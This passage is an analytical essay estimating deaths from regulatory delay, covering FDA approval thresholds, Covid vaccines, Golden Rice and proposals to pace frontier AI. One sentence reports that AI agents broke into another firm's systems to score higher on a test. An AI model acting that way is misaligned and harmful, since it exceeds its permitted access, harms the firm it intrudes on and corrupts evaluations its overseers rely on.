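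| Disease | Severity (c₂) | Best chance of passing a useless drug | The customary 2.5% is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | Too strict |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | Too strict |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% | Too strict |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% | Too strict |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% | Slightly too strict |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 0.06 | 1.5% | Too lax |
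| Breast cancer | 0.05 | 1.4% | Too lax |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | Too lax |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | Too lax |
| Chronic kidney disease | 0.04 | 1.1% | Too lax |

The pancreatic cancer trial has 1,027 patients in each group. At the customary threshold, it would reject an effective drug about 19% of the time, compared with about 1% at the looser threshold. If the drug is useless, the looser threshold adds an average harm of about 0.018 per patient, because an extra 25% of useless drugs get through and each does 0.07 of harm per patient. If the drug works, the looser threshold prevents about 0.127 of harm per patient, seven times the harm it adds when the drug is useless.

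The customary threshold was too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lax for the other five. But those five account for about 74 million of the 97 million cases in the data, so the threshold was too lax for about three-quarters of the cases, though usually by a small margin. FEE nevertheless published Tabarrok's post about the study under a line calling the FDA "far too conservative." Montazerhodjat and Lo themselves call criticism of the FDA as too strict or too lax "uninformed and vacuous" unless the critic specifies the burden of the disease.

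The result for pancreatic cancer also depends on a generous estimate of the harm from rejecting an effective drug. The model counts the whole burden of the disease, as if the drug were a cure, yet it assumes an improvement of only an eighth of a standard deviation. If the drug removed a tenth of the burden, the harm from rejecting it would fall to about 0.07 per patient. The best threshold would then probably let through less than 5% of useless drugs, judging by the result for a similarly rare form of pneumonia with that severity. Companies would also respond to a threshold of 28% by submitting weaker drugs, so a given drug would no longer have an even chance of working.

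The FDA already accepts a greater risk of failure in drugs for patients with few alternatives, according to UCLA Anderson Review, which also describes a newer model meant to make that discretion more systematic. But the customary error rate still strongly influences the agency. In January 2026 a comment on the agency's new guidance, *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), noted with disappointment that the first method the guidance proposes for designing a trial is to calibrate the trial to the rate of wrong approvals.

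### What faster approval cost

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees in exchange for faster reviews. The fees paid for 60% more reviewers (Meadows 2006, *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years*), and by 2002 the agency aimed to finish its reviews in ten months. If the critics are right about delay, the change should have saved many lives.

*Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* counts both kinds of error. It estimates that faster access to drugs saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, while at most 56,000 were lost to drugs approved under the new system and later withdrawn. But the life-years saved were converted from money, apparently at $100,000 each, and the money includes $11 billion to $13 billion in gains to drug companies. The gains to consumers alone, $5 billion to $19 billion, would be worth 50,000 to 190,000 life-years. The low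 end of that range is slightly below 56,000, so patients probably benefited overall, but this is less certain than it seems from the headline figures.

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, studied whether the FDA's review deadlines themselves cause harm. An agency that cares about its reputation has reason to avoid approving a drug it may later have to withdraw, but also to avoid missing a public deadline. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives his corrected results for 1993 to 2005. Of 88 drugs approved close to a deadline, 15% later had severe safety problems, meaning a withdrawal or the FDA's strongest warning, compared with 5% of 226 other drugs. If the deadlines caused the whole difference, they led to about nine more drugs with severe problems.

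Carpenter revised his figures after the FDA found mistakes in them, but the dispute continued. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reanalysed a later study by Carpenter and colleagues with corrected data and more control variables. They found no robust or statistically significant link between time limits and safety. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, so he was defending his own agency, but the objection about control variables is serious because reviewers may leave the most doubtful drugs until last, and such drugs would have more problems with or without a deadline. According to Psychiatric Times, Carpenter proposed relying more on extra staff and less on deadlines, which would make reviews faster without rushing them.

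Vioxx, a painkiller that raised the risk of heart attacks, is the best-known mistaken approval of this period. Its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after about five years on the market and later paid $4.85 billion to settle 30,000 lawsuits. A Mercatus Center paper quotes FDA scientist David Graham calling Vioxx the greatest drug safety catastrophe in American history. Because heart attacks are so common, its victims were for years as hard to identify as the victims of a delayed approval.

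Companies and regulators often find side effects only after a drug is on sale. *Postmarket Drug Safety-Related Actions* followed 560 new drugs for a median of 12 years, and the FDA took safety action on 23% of them. These actions include new warnings and notices to doctors as well as withdrawals, so most don't mean the approval was wrong.

The FDA can also grant accelerated approval, which relies on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, on condition that the company later proves that the drug helps patients. In 2008 the agency gave accelerated approval to Avastin for advanced breast cancer, and in 2011 it revoked that approval because further trials had not shown that patients lived longer. Some women who believed the drug was keeping them alive had asked the FDA to keep the approval.

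### When the people waiting are visible

In 1979, five years after commissioner Schmidt complained about one-sided investigations, Congress held hearings on the drug lag, and the FDA responded with a faster route for important drugs. Patients with rare diseases campaigned for the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which rewarded companies for developing treatments that few people would buy.

AIDS activists had the greatest effect. In October 1988 they demonstrated at the FDA's headquarters, which *Deadly Overcaution* describes as the first time a crowd of the agency's victims had confronted it in person. By then the FDA had approved the AIDS drug AZT in 107 days, when the average review took more than two years. It also made experimental drugs easier to obtain.

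Newspapers printed the number of Covid-19 deaths each day, so everyone could see that people were dying while they waited for a vaccine. Regulators moved quickly. Pfizer applied for emergency authorisation of its vaccine on 20 November 2020, and the FDA granted it on 11 December. The economist Casey Mulligan concludes in *Peltzman Revisited*, a paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits.

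Some critics thought three weeks was still too long. The usual method would greatly overstate the deaths from this delay, because there were few doses at first and vaccines take time to work. With more than 2,000 Americans dying of covid each day by early December, it would give a toll of over 40,000. Suppose that an immediate decision would have protected two million of the most vulnerable people three weeks sooner, that covid would otherwise have killed one in 400 of them in those weeks, and that the vaccine was 90% effective. Under these assumptions, the delay caused about 4,500 deaths.

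Other critics wanted challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers instead of waiting for people to catch the disease. The main trials of the Pfizer vaccine began in late July and produced results in early November, so a challenge trial could have cut at most about 15 weeks from that stage. Testing a few hundred young, healthy volunteers would have revealed little about protection in the elderly and nothing about very rare side effects. The number of lives saved would also have depended on how soon factories could make the doses.

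In April 2021 American regulators paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine for ten days after six women, out of nearly seven million people vaccinated, developed a rare type of blood clot. If the pause delayed a million vaccinations by ten days, it would have prevented about one clot at the rate then known. If the delay gave each person an extra one in 100,000 chance of dying from covid, ten people would have died. The toll would be lower if most people took another vaccine instead, and higher if the news discouraged others from getting vaccinated at all. The pause also gave doctors time to learn how to treat the clots, a benefit this estimate leaves out.

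### Where AI differs from drugs

Estimates of deaths from drug delays depend on trials. The number of patients who would have taken streptokinase is debatable, but researchers had measured its effect on those who took it. A company can run similar trials of an AI program that reads medical scans, and a regulator could set the standard of proof according to the disease. Nobody can run such a trial on a system whose main danger is a worldwide catastrophe, because there would be no comparison group.

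In Montazerhodjat and Lo's model, wrongly approving a drug and wrongly rejecting one affect the same group of patients, whereas an AI catastrophe would also kill bystanders. About 23,000 Americans in their data had pancreatic cancer, and at a severity of 0.71 their loss is equivalent to about 16,000 deaths. A one in 500,000 chance of killing eight billion people would cancel the benefit of curing all of these patients. An AI that cured many diseases could justify a larger risk, but its regulator would need estimates of both the benefit and the risk, and no drug trial supplies these.

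Gieringer and *Deadly Overcaution* both propose letting patients buy unapproved drugs that carry a clear warning. This would avoid much of the delay and let each patient decide what risk to take. But a warning to the patient doesn't protect everyone a drug can harm. Thalidomide injured babies, and DES, a hormone that doctors gave to pregnant women, caused cancer in some of their daughters. With an AI system that might kill bystanders, warning the buyer would not protect most of the people at risk.

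Merck could stop selling Vioxx, and patients could stop taking it. A company can likewise shut down an AI model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall the copies of a model it has published for anyone to download. When AI failures stay local, a regulator can learn from other countries' mistakes, as the FDA did with thalidomide, but letting others go first wouldn't protect its country from a catastrophe that spread from abroad.

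## Golden Rice and the estimates of deaths from opposing it

Broughel's example of an invention that regulators held up was Golden Rice, a genetically modified rice whose grains contain beta-carotene, an orange pigment that the human body turns into vitamin A. Ordinary rice plants make the pigment in their leaves but not in the grain. As Wesseler and Zilberman explain in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (2014), scientists added two genes that restart production in the grain.

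Children who get too little vitamin A first stop seeing well in dim light. A severe shortage dries and scars the surface of the eye, causing permanent blindness. It also weakens the immune system, so children die of infections that others survive, chiefly diarrhoea and measles. According to a World Health Organization (WHO) estimate that campaigners still repeat, 250,000 to 500,000 children go blind from vitamin A deficiency each year, and half of them die within twelve months. When one of these children dies of measles, the doctor records measles as the cause, and the family has no reason to connect the death to a lack of Golden Rice.

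The usual remedy is a large dose of vitamin A twice a year. *Trend and Burden of Vitamin A Deficiency in 1990–2021* (Lin, Qi and Sun, 2025) reports that in children with poor diets each dose helps for three months at most, and that many children who need the doses don't get them. Golden Rice would supply a little vitamin A every day through a food that families already eat.

### From the laboratory to the Supreme Court

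Researchers produced a prototype of Golden Rice in 1999 and expected farmers to have commercial varieties by 2002. A line with much more beta-carotene followed in 2005. Food safety regulators in Australia and New Zealand, Canada and the United States accepted the rice in 2018, and those in the Philippines did so in December 2019. In July 2021 the Philippines became the first country to let farmers grow it commercially, according to PhilRice, the state rice institute that developed the local version. *Golden Rice Delay Dashboard* (Abi Olvera, 2026) notes that an application in Bangladesh has waited for a decision since 2017, and it includes a widely reported estimate of the deaths from delay.

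In April 2023 the Philippine Supreme Court granted opponents of Golden Rice a writ of kalikasan, a remedy that protects the constitutional right to a healthy environment. Servallos (2023), in *SC issues writ vs GMO golden rice, eggplant*, names Masipag, a network of farmers and scientists, as the lead petitioner. Greenpeace Southeast Asia was another petitioner. On 17 April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permit for the rice and ordered PhilRice to stop growing and testing it. Pulta (2024), in *CA issues Writ of Kalikasan vs. Golden Rice, Bt Eggplant*, reports that the court found no "full scientific certainty" about the crop's effects, good or bad, and held that the precautionary principle therefore required the government to guard against serious and irreversible damage to the environment.

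If officials need full certainty before they approve a crop, they will never approve one, because nobody can be certain about a plant that few farmers have grown. But the court also found faults in how the government assesses and monitors modified crops, and agencies can fix those. NAST PHL's *766 more National Scientists, Academicians, and top scientists signed the National Academy* (2024) describes a statement in which agricultural scientists at the country's science academy said the decision delayed overdue innovations for no good reason.

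PhilRice asked the Supreme Court to reverse the ruling. In December 2025, Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025) reported that the court was still reviewing the case and that the ban remained in force. Olvera lists the case as pending in June 2026, and no final decision appears to have followed by early December. But Philippine regulators approved a different modified rice, with extra iron and zinc, in April 2026, according to *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026), a report by ISAAA, which promotes crop biotechnology.

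### What India's government must have feared

India did not introduce the rice, and Wesseler and Zilberman use that fact to work out how much its government must have feared doing so. In their model, the government knows the health benefits and the ordinary costs, but it also worries about a further cost, such as harm to the environment or the loss of an election. Wesseler and Zilberman call this a perceived cost because nobody can observe it directly. The government can introduce the rice at once, or wait until it learns whether the worry is justified.

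Wesseler and Zilberman value a year of healthy life at $500, which they acknowledge is low, and put the health benefits of a 2002 launch at about $2.78 billion. Subtracting about $20 million for publicity and plant breeding leaves a net benefit of $2.76 billion. They then assume that the worry has an even chance of proving unfounded and that the government expects to wait ten years to find out. With future benefits discounted by 3% a year, the option of waiting is worth $1.07 billion. A government that weighed costs and benefits would therefore wait only if the perceived cost were at least the difference, $1.70 billion, or about $199 million a year for ten years. They take this as a minimum measure of the opposition's economic power.

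They also estimate that ten years of delay caused the loss of about 1.4 million life-years in India, or 2.04 million if later losses count as much as earlier ones. Some reports gave this as 1.4 million lives, a serious mistake because the unit is the disability-adjusted life-year, and one child's death accounts for many of them. At the rate Olvera uses, 28 life-years per death, even the larger total would equal at most about 73,000 deaths. The actual number of deaths would be smaller, because part of the loss is blindness and illness in children who survive.

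Both results assume that India could have planted Golden Rice in 2002, when the improved line did not yet exist. If breeders had nothing ready for farmers, officials had nothing to approve, and the $199 million does not measure anyone's fears. The estimated cost also depends heavily on the government's uncertainty. If the government had been sure that the worry was unfounded and that approval would come in exactly ten years, a perceived cost of $707 million would have been enough to explain the delay, which is less than half the estimate that allows for uncertainty.

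The model is more useful for understanding tactics. A government that expects an answer soon gives up little by waiting, so it gives more weight to an uncertain danger. Each dollar of perceived cost counts as much as $1.63 of ordinary cost when the answer is ten years away, and $1.89 when it is two years away. Opponents therefore gain most by raising a new objection shortly before a decision, whether or not the objection is sound. An AI company could use the same tactic against a safety rule.

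### How Olvera arrives at 106,000 deaths

Olvera, research director at the Golden Gate Institute for AI, published her estimate in June 2026. She calculates that the campaign against Golden Rice caused the deaths of about 106,000 children in eleven countries between 2006 and 2024, with a range from 71,000 to 141,000. India accounts for 79,000 of the estimated deaths. She published all her inputs and code, so anyone can check the calculation.

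She first estimates how much vitamin A the rice would supply. The average Indian in her data eats 145 kg of rice a year, and she assumes that a young child eats 30% as much, or about 119 grams a day. At 6.3 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram, that rice initially contains about 750 micrograms of beta-carotene. Storage leaves 65% of it and cooking leaves 60% of the remainder, which comes to 293 micrograms. The body needs 3.8 micrograms of beta-carotene to make one microgram of vitamin A, so the child would get 77 micrograms of vitamin A a day, 19% of the 400 a child needs.

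The next step is to estimate how many deaths this would prevent. In 2021, on Olvera's figures, about 665,000 Indian children died before the age of five. She takes 37% of Indian children to be deficient that year, and a deficient child to be 1.75 times as likely to die as one who gets enough vitamin A. The share of deaths due to the deficiency is then

(0.37 × 0.75) / (1 + 0.37 × 0.75) ≈ 22%,

or about 145,000 deaths. She takes off 42% for children whom vitamin A doses already protect, which leaves 84,000.

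Olvera assumes that Indian farmers would have begun planting Golden Rice in 2009 and taken it up slowly at first, so that by 2021 it would have reached about a third of these children. She also assumes that the first micrograms of vitamin A help most, so a child who gets 19% of the daily need avoids 37% of the extra risk. Finally, she cuts the result by a quarter because trials disagree about how many deaths vitamin A prevents. She estimates that Golden Rice would have saved about 7,800 lives in India in 2021. She repeats the calculation for each year and country and adds up the results.

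The published range of 71,000 to 141,000 deaths reflects only the disagreement among the vitamin A trials. One way of pooling them suggests that vitamin A reduces child deaths by 24%. Another suggests 12%, because it gives full weight to the largest trial, which found almost no effect. Every other input stays fixed, so the true uncertainty is much wider than the range.

Olvera's figure for blindness, 210,000 to 425,000 children, is less reliable. She multiplies the number of deaths by two and by four to get it. To calculate the healthy years lost, she then assumes that each blinded child lives about 35 more years. But if the WHO is right that half of such children die within a year, she has counted many years of blindness that those children would not have lived through, and some of them are probably also among the 106,000 dead. Her total of 7 to 12 million healthy years lost is therefore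 probably too high even if the number of deaths is right.

### Changing the inputs

In Olvera's formula, the estimated number of deaths from opposing Golden Rice is proportional to the amount of vitamin A a child would get from the rice, raised to the power 0.6. If the rice supplies half as much, the estimate falls by about a third. The estimate can easily be recalculated with other inputs, including some from her own sources.

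| Input changed | Olvera's value | Alternative | Vitamin A per Indian child per day | Deaths, 2006–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 77 micrograms | 106,000 |
| Beta-carotene per gram, as measured in Bangladesh | 6.3 micrograms | 9 micrograms | 110 micrograms | 131,000 |
| Share that survives cooking | 60% | 75% | 96 micrograms | 121,000 |
| Beta-carotene per gram, as measured in the Philippines | 6.3 micrograms | 3.57 micrograms | 44 micrograms | 75,000 |
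| Beta-carotene needed for one microgram of vitamin A | 3.8 micrograms | 12 micrograms | 24 micrograms | 53,000 |
| Share that survives storage | 65% | 13% | 15 micrograms | 40,000 |
| The last three together | | | 3 micrograms | 14,000 |

The storage figure is the weakest of Olvera's choices. She says 65% of the beta-carotene remains after three to six months in a tropical climate, but the study she cites found about 60% left after three weeks and 13% after ten. Families who grow rice often eat one harvest over many months. If they ate it evenly over half a year, and the beta-carotene halved every 25 days, as in the study, until it levelled off at 13%, an average of about a quarter would remain when the rice was eaten. The death toll would then be about 60,000. The International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) is breeding lines that lose less beta-carotene.

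The 12 to 1 conversion rate is probably too pessimistic. It is the WHO's general figure for plants, many of which hold beta-carotene in tough green tissue that the gut breaks down poorly. When researchers fed Golden Rice to healthy adults, they measured 3.8 to 1. A later study led by the same researcher found a better rate in children, 2.3 to 1, but the journal retracted that paper because the researchers had not disclosed that the rice was genetically modified. Nobody has measured the rate in badly undernourished children, who need the vitamin most and may absorb less of it.

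So 14,000 is a low estimate that requires three unfavourable inputs at once, one of them doubtful. Olvera could also overestimate the benefit by assuming that the first micrograms help most, a pattern she estimated rather than measured. If the benefit were proportional to the dose, her main figure would fall to about 54,000 and the low estimate to about 2,000.

The toll also depends on how many farmers would have planted the rice. Olvera assumes that it would eventually have covered 70% of each country's suitable crop, partly because Filipino farmers took up a rice called IR8 at that scale between 1966 and 1980. But IR8 gave farmers bigger harvests, while Golden Rice offers them the same harvest at best and benefits children who may live in another household. Shoppers would also have to accept yellow rice. ISAAA's *Building Public Trust and Improving Market Access Could Strengthen Golden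 Rice Acceptance* (2026) describes a Philippine study in which acceptance went together with good communication and with the belief that the rice would be easy to buy. If Golden Rice had reached 35% of the suitable crop instead of 70%, the toll would be half as large.

### The deaths that other measures prevented

Critics of the estimate say its death figures are out of date. In *Global, regional, and national burden of vitamin A deficiency (1990–2021)*, Qin, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that vitamin A deficiency killed about 188,000 people worldwide in 1990 and about 17,000 in 2021, a fall of 91%. Their data come from the Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates deaths by cause in every country. Using the same study, Lin and colleagues report that deaths in South Asia fell from about 65,000 to about 1,800.

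Olvera's method therefore implies that Golden Rice would have saved 7,800 children in India in 2021, more than four times as many people as vitamin A deficiency killed in all of South Asia according to the other data. If South Asian deaths fell at a steady rate from 1990 to 2021 and kept falling afterwards, Olvera's assumptions about adoption and dose would imply that Golden Rice could have saved a total of only about 2,400 people in the region by 2024, not 79,000 in India.

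Part of the difference comes from how many children she estimates are deficient. She starts with a survey from around 2000, which found that 57% of Indian children were deficient, and lowers that figure by 2% a year, which gives 40% for 2017. A national survey from 2016 to 2018, which she lists among her references, used a newer method and found 17.5%. Using 17.5% instead would halve the number of Indian deaths she attributes to the deficiency in 2017.

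The lower death estimates are no more certain, however. The global estimate for 2021 has a margin of error from below zero to about 76,000 deaths. It also counts only deaths from diarrhoea and measles, so it would miss any children who died of other infections because they lacked vitamin A. Olvera's approach can include those deaths, but it may also attribute deaths caused by poverty to the deficiency, since children who lack vitamin A tend to lack much else. An Indian analysis she cites found that the link between vitamin A doses and survival disappeared once researchers adjusted for such differences. The toll in India could plausibly be a few thousand or several tens of thousands.

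The fall in deaths, whatever its exact size, happened almost entirely without Golden Rice. Lin and colleagues credit twice-yearly vitamin A doses for much of it, and Qin and colleagues also point to economic development. Multiplying the 1990 deaths by the years of delay would therefore count as victims many children who survived because they received vitamin A capsules.

### The opponents' reasons

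Greenpeace argued in 2005 that a two-year-old would have to eat about 3 kg of the rice a day to get enough vitamin A. That figure is correct for the weakest form of Golden Rice, which has 1.6 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram, if the body turns 12 micrograms of beta-carotene into 1 microgram of vitamin A. With Olvera's inputs, the amount is about 620 grams a day, even after losses in storage and cooking. That is still more than a small child eats, but nobody intended the rice to be a child's only source of the vitamin. In 2012 Greenpeace said that Golden Rice could make malnutrition worse. Wesseler and Zilberman say this contradicts the findings of studies on diets rich in vitamin A.

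Greenpeace also said that cheaper remedies existed. Wesseler and Zilberman replied that capsules and fortified foods had been available for years and had not solved the problem. The later death figures support Greenpeace on this point, at least in South Asia. But the rice might still have helped, since many children miss their doses and the protection wears off between doses.

A third complaint was that the project was an industry ploy to win acceptance for other modified crops. Genetic Literacy Project's *Activists played 'no role' in delaying Golden Rice* responds that companies donated their technology and patents and will not own any of the result. This rebuts the claim that they would profit from Golden Rice itself, but a company could still gain if the crop made people more willing to accept its other products.

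Some of the most determined opponents are Filipino farmers. In 2013 protesters uprooted a trial plot in the province of Camarines Sur. Ten years later a local farmers' leader promised to do it again if necessary and said that the rice would do nothing for the community's welfare, according to Mongabay's *Is the genetically modified, nutrient-rich Golden Rice as safe as promised* (2023). Masipag made a fuller version of this argument in June 2026, against the new iron and zinc rice. Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026) reports the group's view that malnutrition comes from poverty, rising prices and falling real wages, and that modified seed could trap small farmers in debt. Poverty is an underlying cause, but a child who is deficient now can't wait for wages to rise, and a government can try to raise incomes and improve rice at the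 same time.

### Was the rice ready, and who held it back?

Olvera attributes the delay to a campaign led by Greenpeace. A headline in the libertarian magazine Reason, *Over 100,000 Kids Have Died Due to Greenpeace Blocking Genetically Enhanced Rice*, attributes the entire toll to Greenpeace alone. But Olvera's formula compares what happened with a world in which farmers in the eleven countries began planting Golden Rice between 2006 and 2013. It does not separate Greenpeace's influence from that of other opponents, cautious regulators or slow plant breeding.

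Olvera treats the rice as ready in 2005, the year researchers published the improved line, and assumes Filipino farmers would have been planting it a year later. But that line was a laboratory plant. Breeders still had to cross its trait into the varieties that farmers in each country grow and check that the offspring yielded as much as those varieties.

In 2016 the anthropologist Glenn Stone and the rice researcher Dominic Glover found little evidence that activists had delayed Golden Rice. The rice had not succeeded in test plots at the Philippine breeding institutes, and its developers had not yet submitted it to the regulator. Protesters had destroyed only one small plot out of many in 2013. The Philippine Supreme Court had suspended trials of genetically modified crops, but too recently to explain why the work had taken more than twenty years. Washington University in St. Louis summarises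 the study in *Genetically modified Golden Rice falls short on lifesaving promises*.

Moving the launch date changes Olvera's result more than any single input in the table. If India's launch moves from 2009 to 2014, the toll there falls from 79,000 to about 27,000. With a launch in 2019, when the Philippines approved the rice as food, it falls to about 4,400. The drop is steep because farmers adopt a new crop slowly at first, and because fewer Indian children were dying each year anyway.

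Defenders of Golden Rice reply that regulation slowed the breeding. Genetic Literacy Project quotes Adrian Dubock of the Golden Rice Humanitarian Board, who says that regulation of modified crops shaped and impeded the research from the board's first meeting in August 2000. The Cartagena Protocol, an international agreement on such crops, made it increasingly hard for breeders in different countries to share seed. Some institutions feared legal liability, and many international organisations quietly avoided the project. Greenpeace has claimed credit for helping to create the protocol. If Dubock is right, Stone and Glover were correct that the rice was not ready, but activists were partly to blame.

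Both accounts can be true, but it is hard to decide how many years of delay to assign to each cause. The Philippines approved a modified insect-resistant maize in 2002, and farmers there now grow modified maize on 741,000 hectares, so neither the rules nor the protests made approval impossible. But maize seed earns money that can pay for safety studies, whereas Golden Rice depended on donations. A speaker at ISAAA's workshop for judges said the safety assessment of a modified crop takes 10 to 14 years. Counting from 2005, a project without protests would have finished between 2015 and 2019, unless protests are part of the reason assessments take that long. Genetic Literacy Project, which rejects Stone's conclusion, admits that nobody can prove exactly how much difference activists made.

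In 2016, 107 Nobel laureates called on Greenpeace to stop its campaign against Golden Rice and asked whether the campaign amounted to a crime against humanity. Wilhelmina Pelegrina of Greenpeace Southeast Asia replied that it was false to accuse anyone of blocking Golden Rice, Genetic Literacy Project reported. Her claim could be defended when nobody had applied for approval. It is no longer true, because Greenpeace helped bring the case that led the Court of Appeals to revoke the permit in 2024.

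The delay from the court's ruling has the clearest cause, since Filipino farmers had already begun to grow the rice, but it accounts for few deaths. Olvera estimates that if all the rice grown in the Philippines were Golden Rice, it would save about 130 children a year. If planting had followed her adoption curve from the 2021 approval onwards, the rice would have saved about 40 children between the ruling and the end of 2026. Nearly all of the 106,000 deaths she estimates come from earlier years and from other countries, where it is much harder to say who delayed the rice.

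### The same calculation for an AI cure

Suppose an AI system could design a drug that prevents 100,000 deaths a year, and a safety rule delays the design by two years. Multiplying the two gives 200,000 deaths. If only a third of the patients would have received the drug during those years, the toll is about 67,000. If doctors would have saved half of those patients with another treatment, it falls to about 33,000. And if a shortage of clinical trials would have held the drug back for 18 of the 24 months anyway, the rule is responsible for only about 8,000 deaths.

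Each of these corrections can be wrong. The rule might have caused the shortage of trials, if investors stopped paying for laboratories because they expected no new drugs to test. Dubock's argument about breeding has the same form, and if it holds for medicine, most of the 33,000 deaths would again be attributable to the rule. Anyone who blames a rule for a given number of deaths has to say what companies, hospitals and investors would have done without it. That is easier when an order withdraws a product already in use, as the Philippine ruling did, than when a rule limits the training of new AI models.

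## How many deaths would slower AI cause?

About 170,000 people die in the world every day, or roughly 62 million a year. If advanced AI could have saved every one of them, each day of delay would cost 170,000 lives. But AI won't prevent every death, some cures won't need the most advanced AI, and a pause may hold up cures by much less than its own length. A better estimate is

deaths from delay = 170,000 × p × f × d.

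Here p is the share of deaths that AI could prevent, f is the share of those deaths that only frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems) could prevent, and d is the number of days by which the cures are actually delayed.

The formula counts deaths in the future, when the cures would otherwise have arrived, because using a new model to design, test and manufacture a drug would take more than a few months. It also counts every death equally, although a cure that gives a child seventy more years does more good than one that gives a ninety-year-old two.

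### From six weeks to three days

During 2026, many people who build AI came to favour "pacing" it. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines pacing as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a specified level of capability. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, commented there that AI will bring enormous benefits, including cures, but that companies need a way to pace the riskiest capabilities. The same month, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quoted OpenAI's Sam Altman as saying that the industry might have to slow down so that society could prepare. OpenAI's AI agents had just broken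 into another firm's systems to score higher on a test.

In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for an AI slowdown. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by the evening of the same day, according to *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* (Parekh, 2026). Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea two days earlier.

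In late November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Amodei says the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. He says no safety incident prompted the decision.

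Anthropic postponed one stage of its work for six weeks but carried on with the rest of its research, so the delay's toll is far below the roughly 7.1 million people who die worldwide in six weeks. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. If it delayed cures by the same amount, the toll would be at most 340,000 to 510,000 deaths, which assumes that AI could prevent every death and that every cure needed a frontier model. If AI could prevent 30% of deaths and needed a frontier model for half of those, the toll would be 51,000 to 77,000.

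This is only an illustration, because both shares are guesses and the estimate of two to three days was not about medicine. Lifland thinks that estimate is slightly too low even for dangerous capabilities. A commenter on the LessWrong post says that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models' capabilities to safety work, which would slow later models too. But Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a rival's model would have found a particular cure first, Anthropic's delay would not make patients wait longer for it.

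### Longer delays

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also proposes a law that would slow every company. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on its own.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) finds that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The company has to wait again after each new model, so the total delay is longer than a single wait. But it is shorter than all the waits added together because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland gives similar figures for the arrival of AI that can do nearly all white-collar work, but both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, so their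 agreement adds little evidence.

| Measure | Days by which advanced AI arrives later | All deaths in that time | If AI could prevent 30% of deaths and half of those need frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | 2–3 | 340,000–510,000 | 51,000–77,000 |
| 14-day wait after each new model | 37 | 6.3 million | 940,000 |
| 60-day wait after each new model | 126 | 21 million | 3.2 million |
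| One extra year | 365 | 62 million | 9.3 million |
| Ten extra years | 3,650 | 620 million | 93 million |

Some people who fear a catastrophe want delays closer to the bottom of the table. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's models remain before AI reaches a critical level. Even if all work stopped during each 14-day wait, the six waits would add only 84 days. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an agreement with China. People who want a ten-year delay can't defend it by citing the small death toll of Anthropic's six weeks.

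The value of d also affects how much safety a delay adds. If dangerous capabilities arrive three days later, safety researchers have only three more days to prepare for them, although Anthropic's security team may still make good use of its six weeks. An advocate of delay therefore can't easily claim both that it does patients almost no harm and that it gives researchers much more time. A critic who blames Anthropic for six weeks of deaths should likewise credit it with six weeks of preparation. Bostrom's timing model is an attempt to weigh the deaths from delay against the added safety.

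A delay might also last longer than planned. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on a surge of investment that would be hard to restart, so a pause would probably turn into an "AI winter", a long period with little money for research. In that case, a planned one-year delay could last ten years, and the death toll would be ten times the figure in the table. Short interruptions don't seem to have this effect. Parekh reports that the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June 2026, yet in late November wolajacy still described investment as an enormous flywheel. Investors would be more likely to lose patience during a pause of several years.

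### An optimist who wants to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) shares the hopes of people who want to speed AI up, and predicts that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He writes that he survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago, and that his father died of a disease that was cured just a few years later. Nobody can identify most of the people who die because a cure came late, but Amodei knows that his father was one of them.

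He still asks for slower progress. He argues that AI now does much of the work of building its successors and could advance faster than people's ability to control it. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

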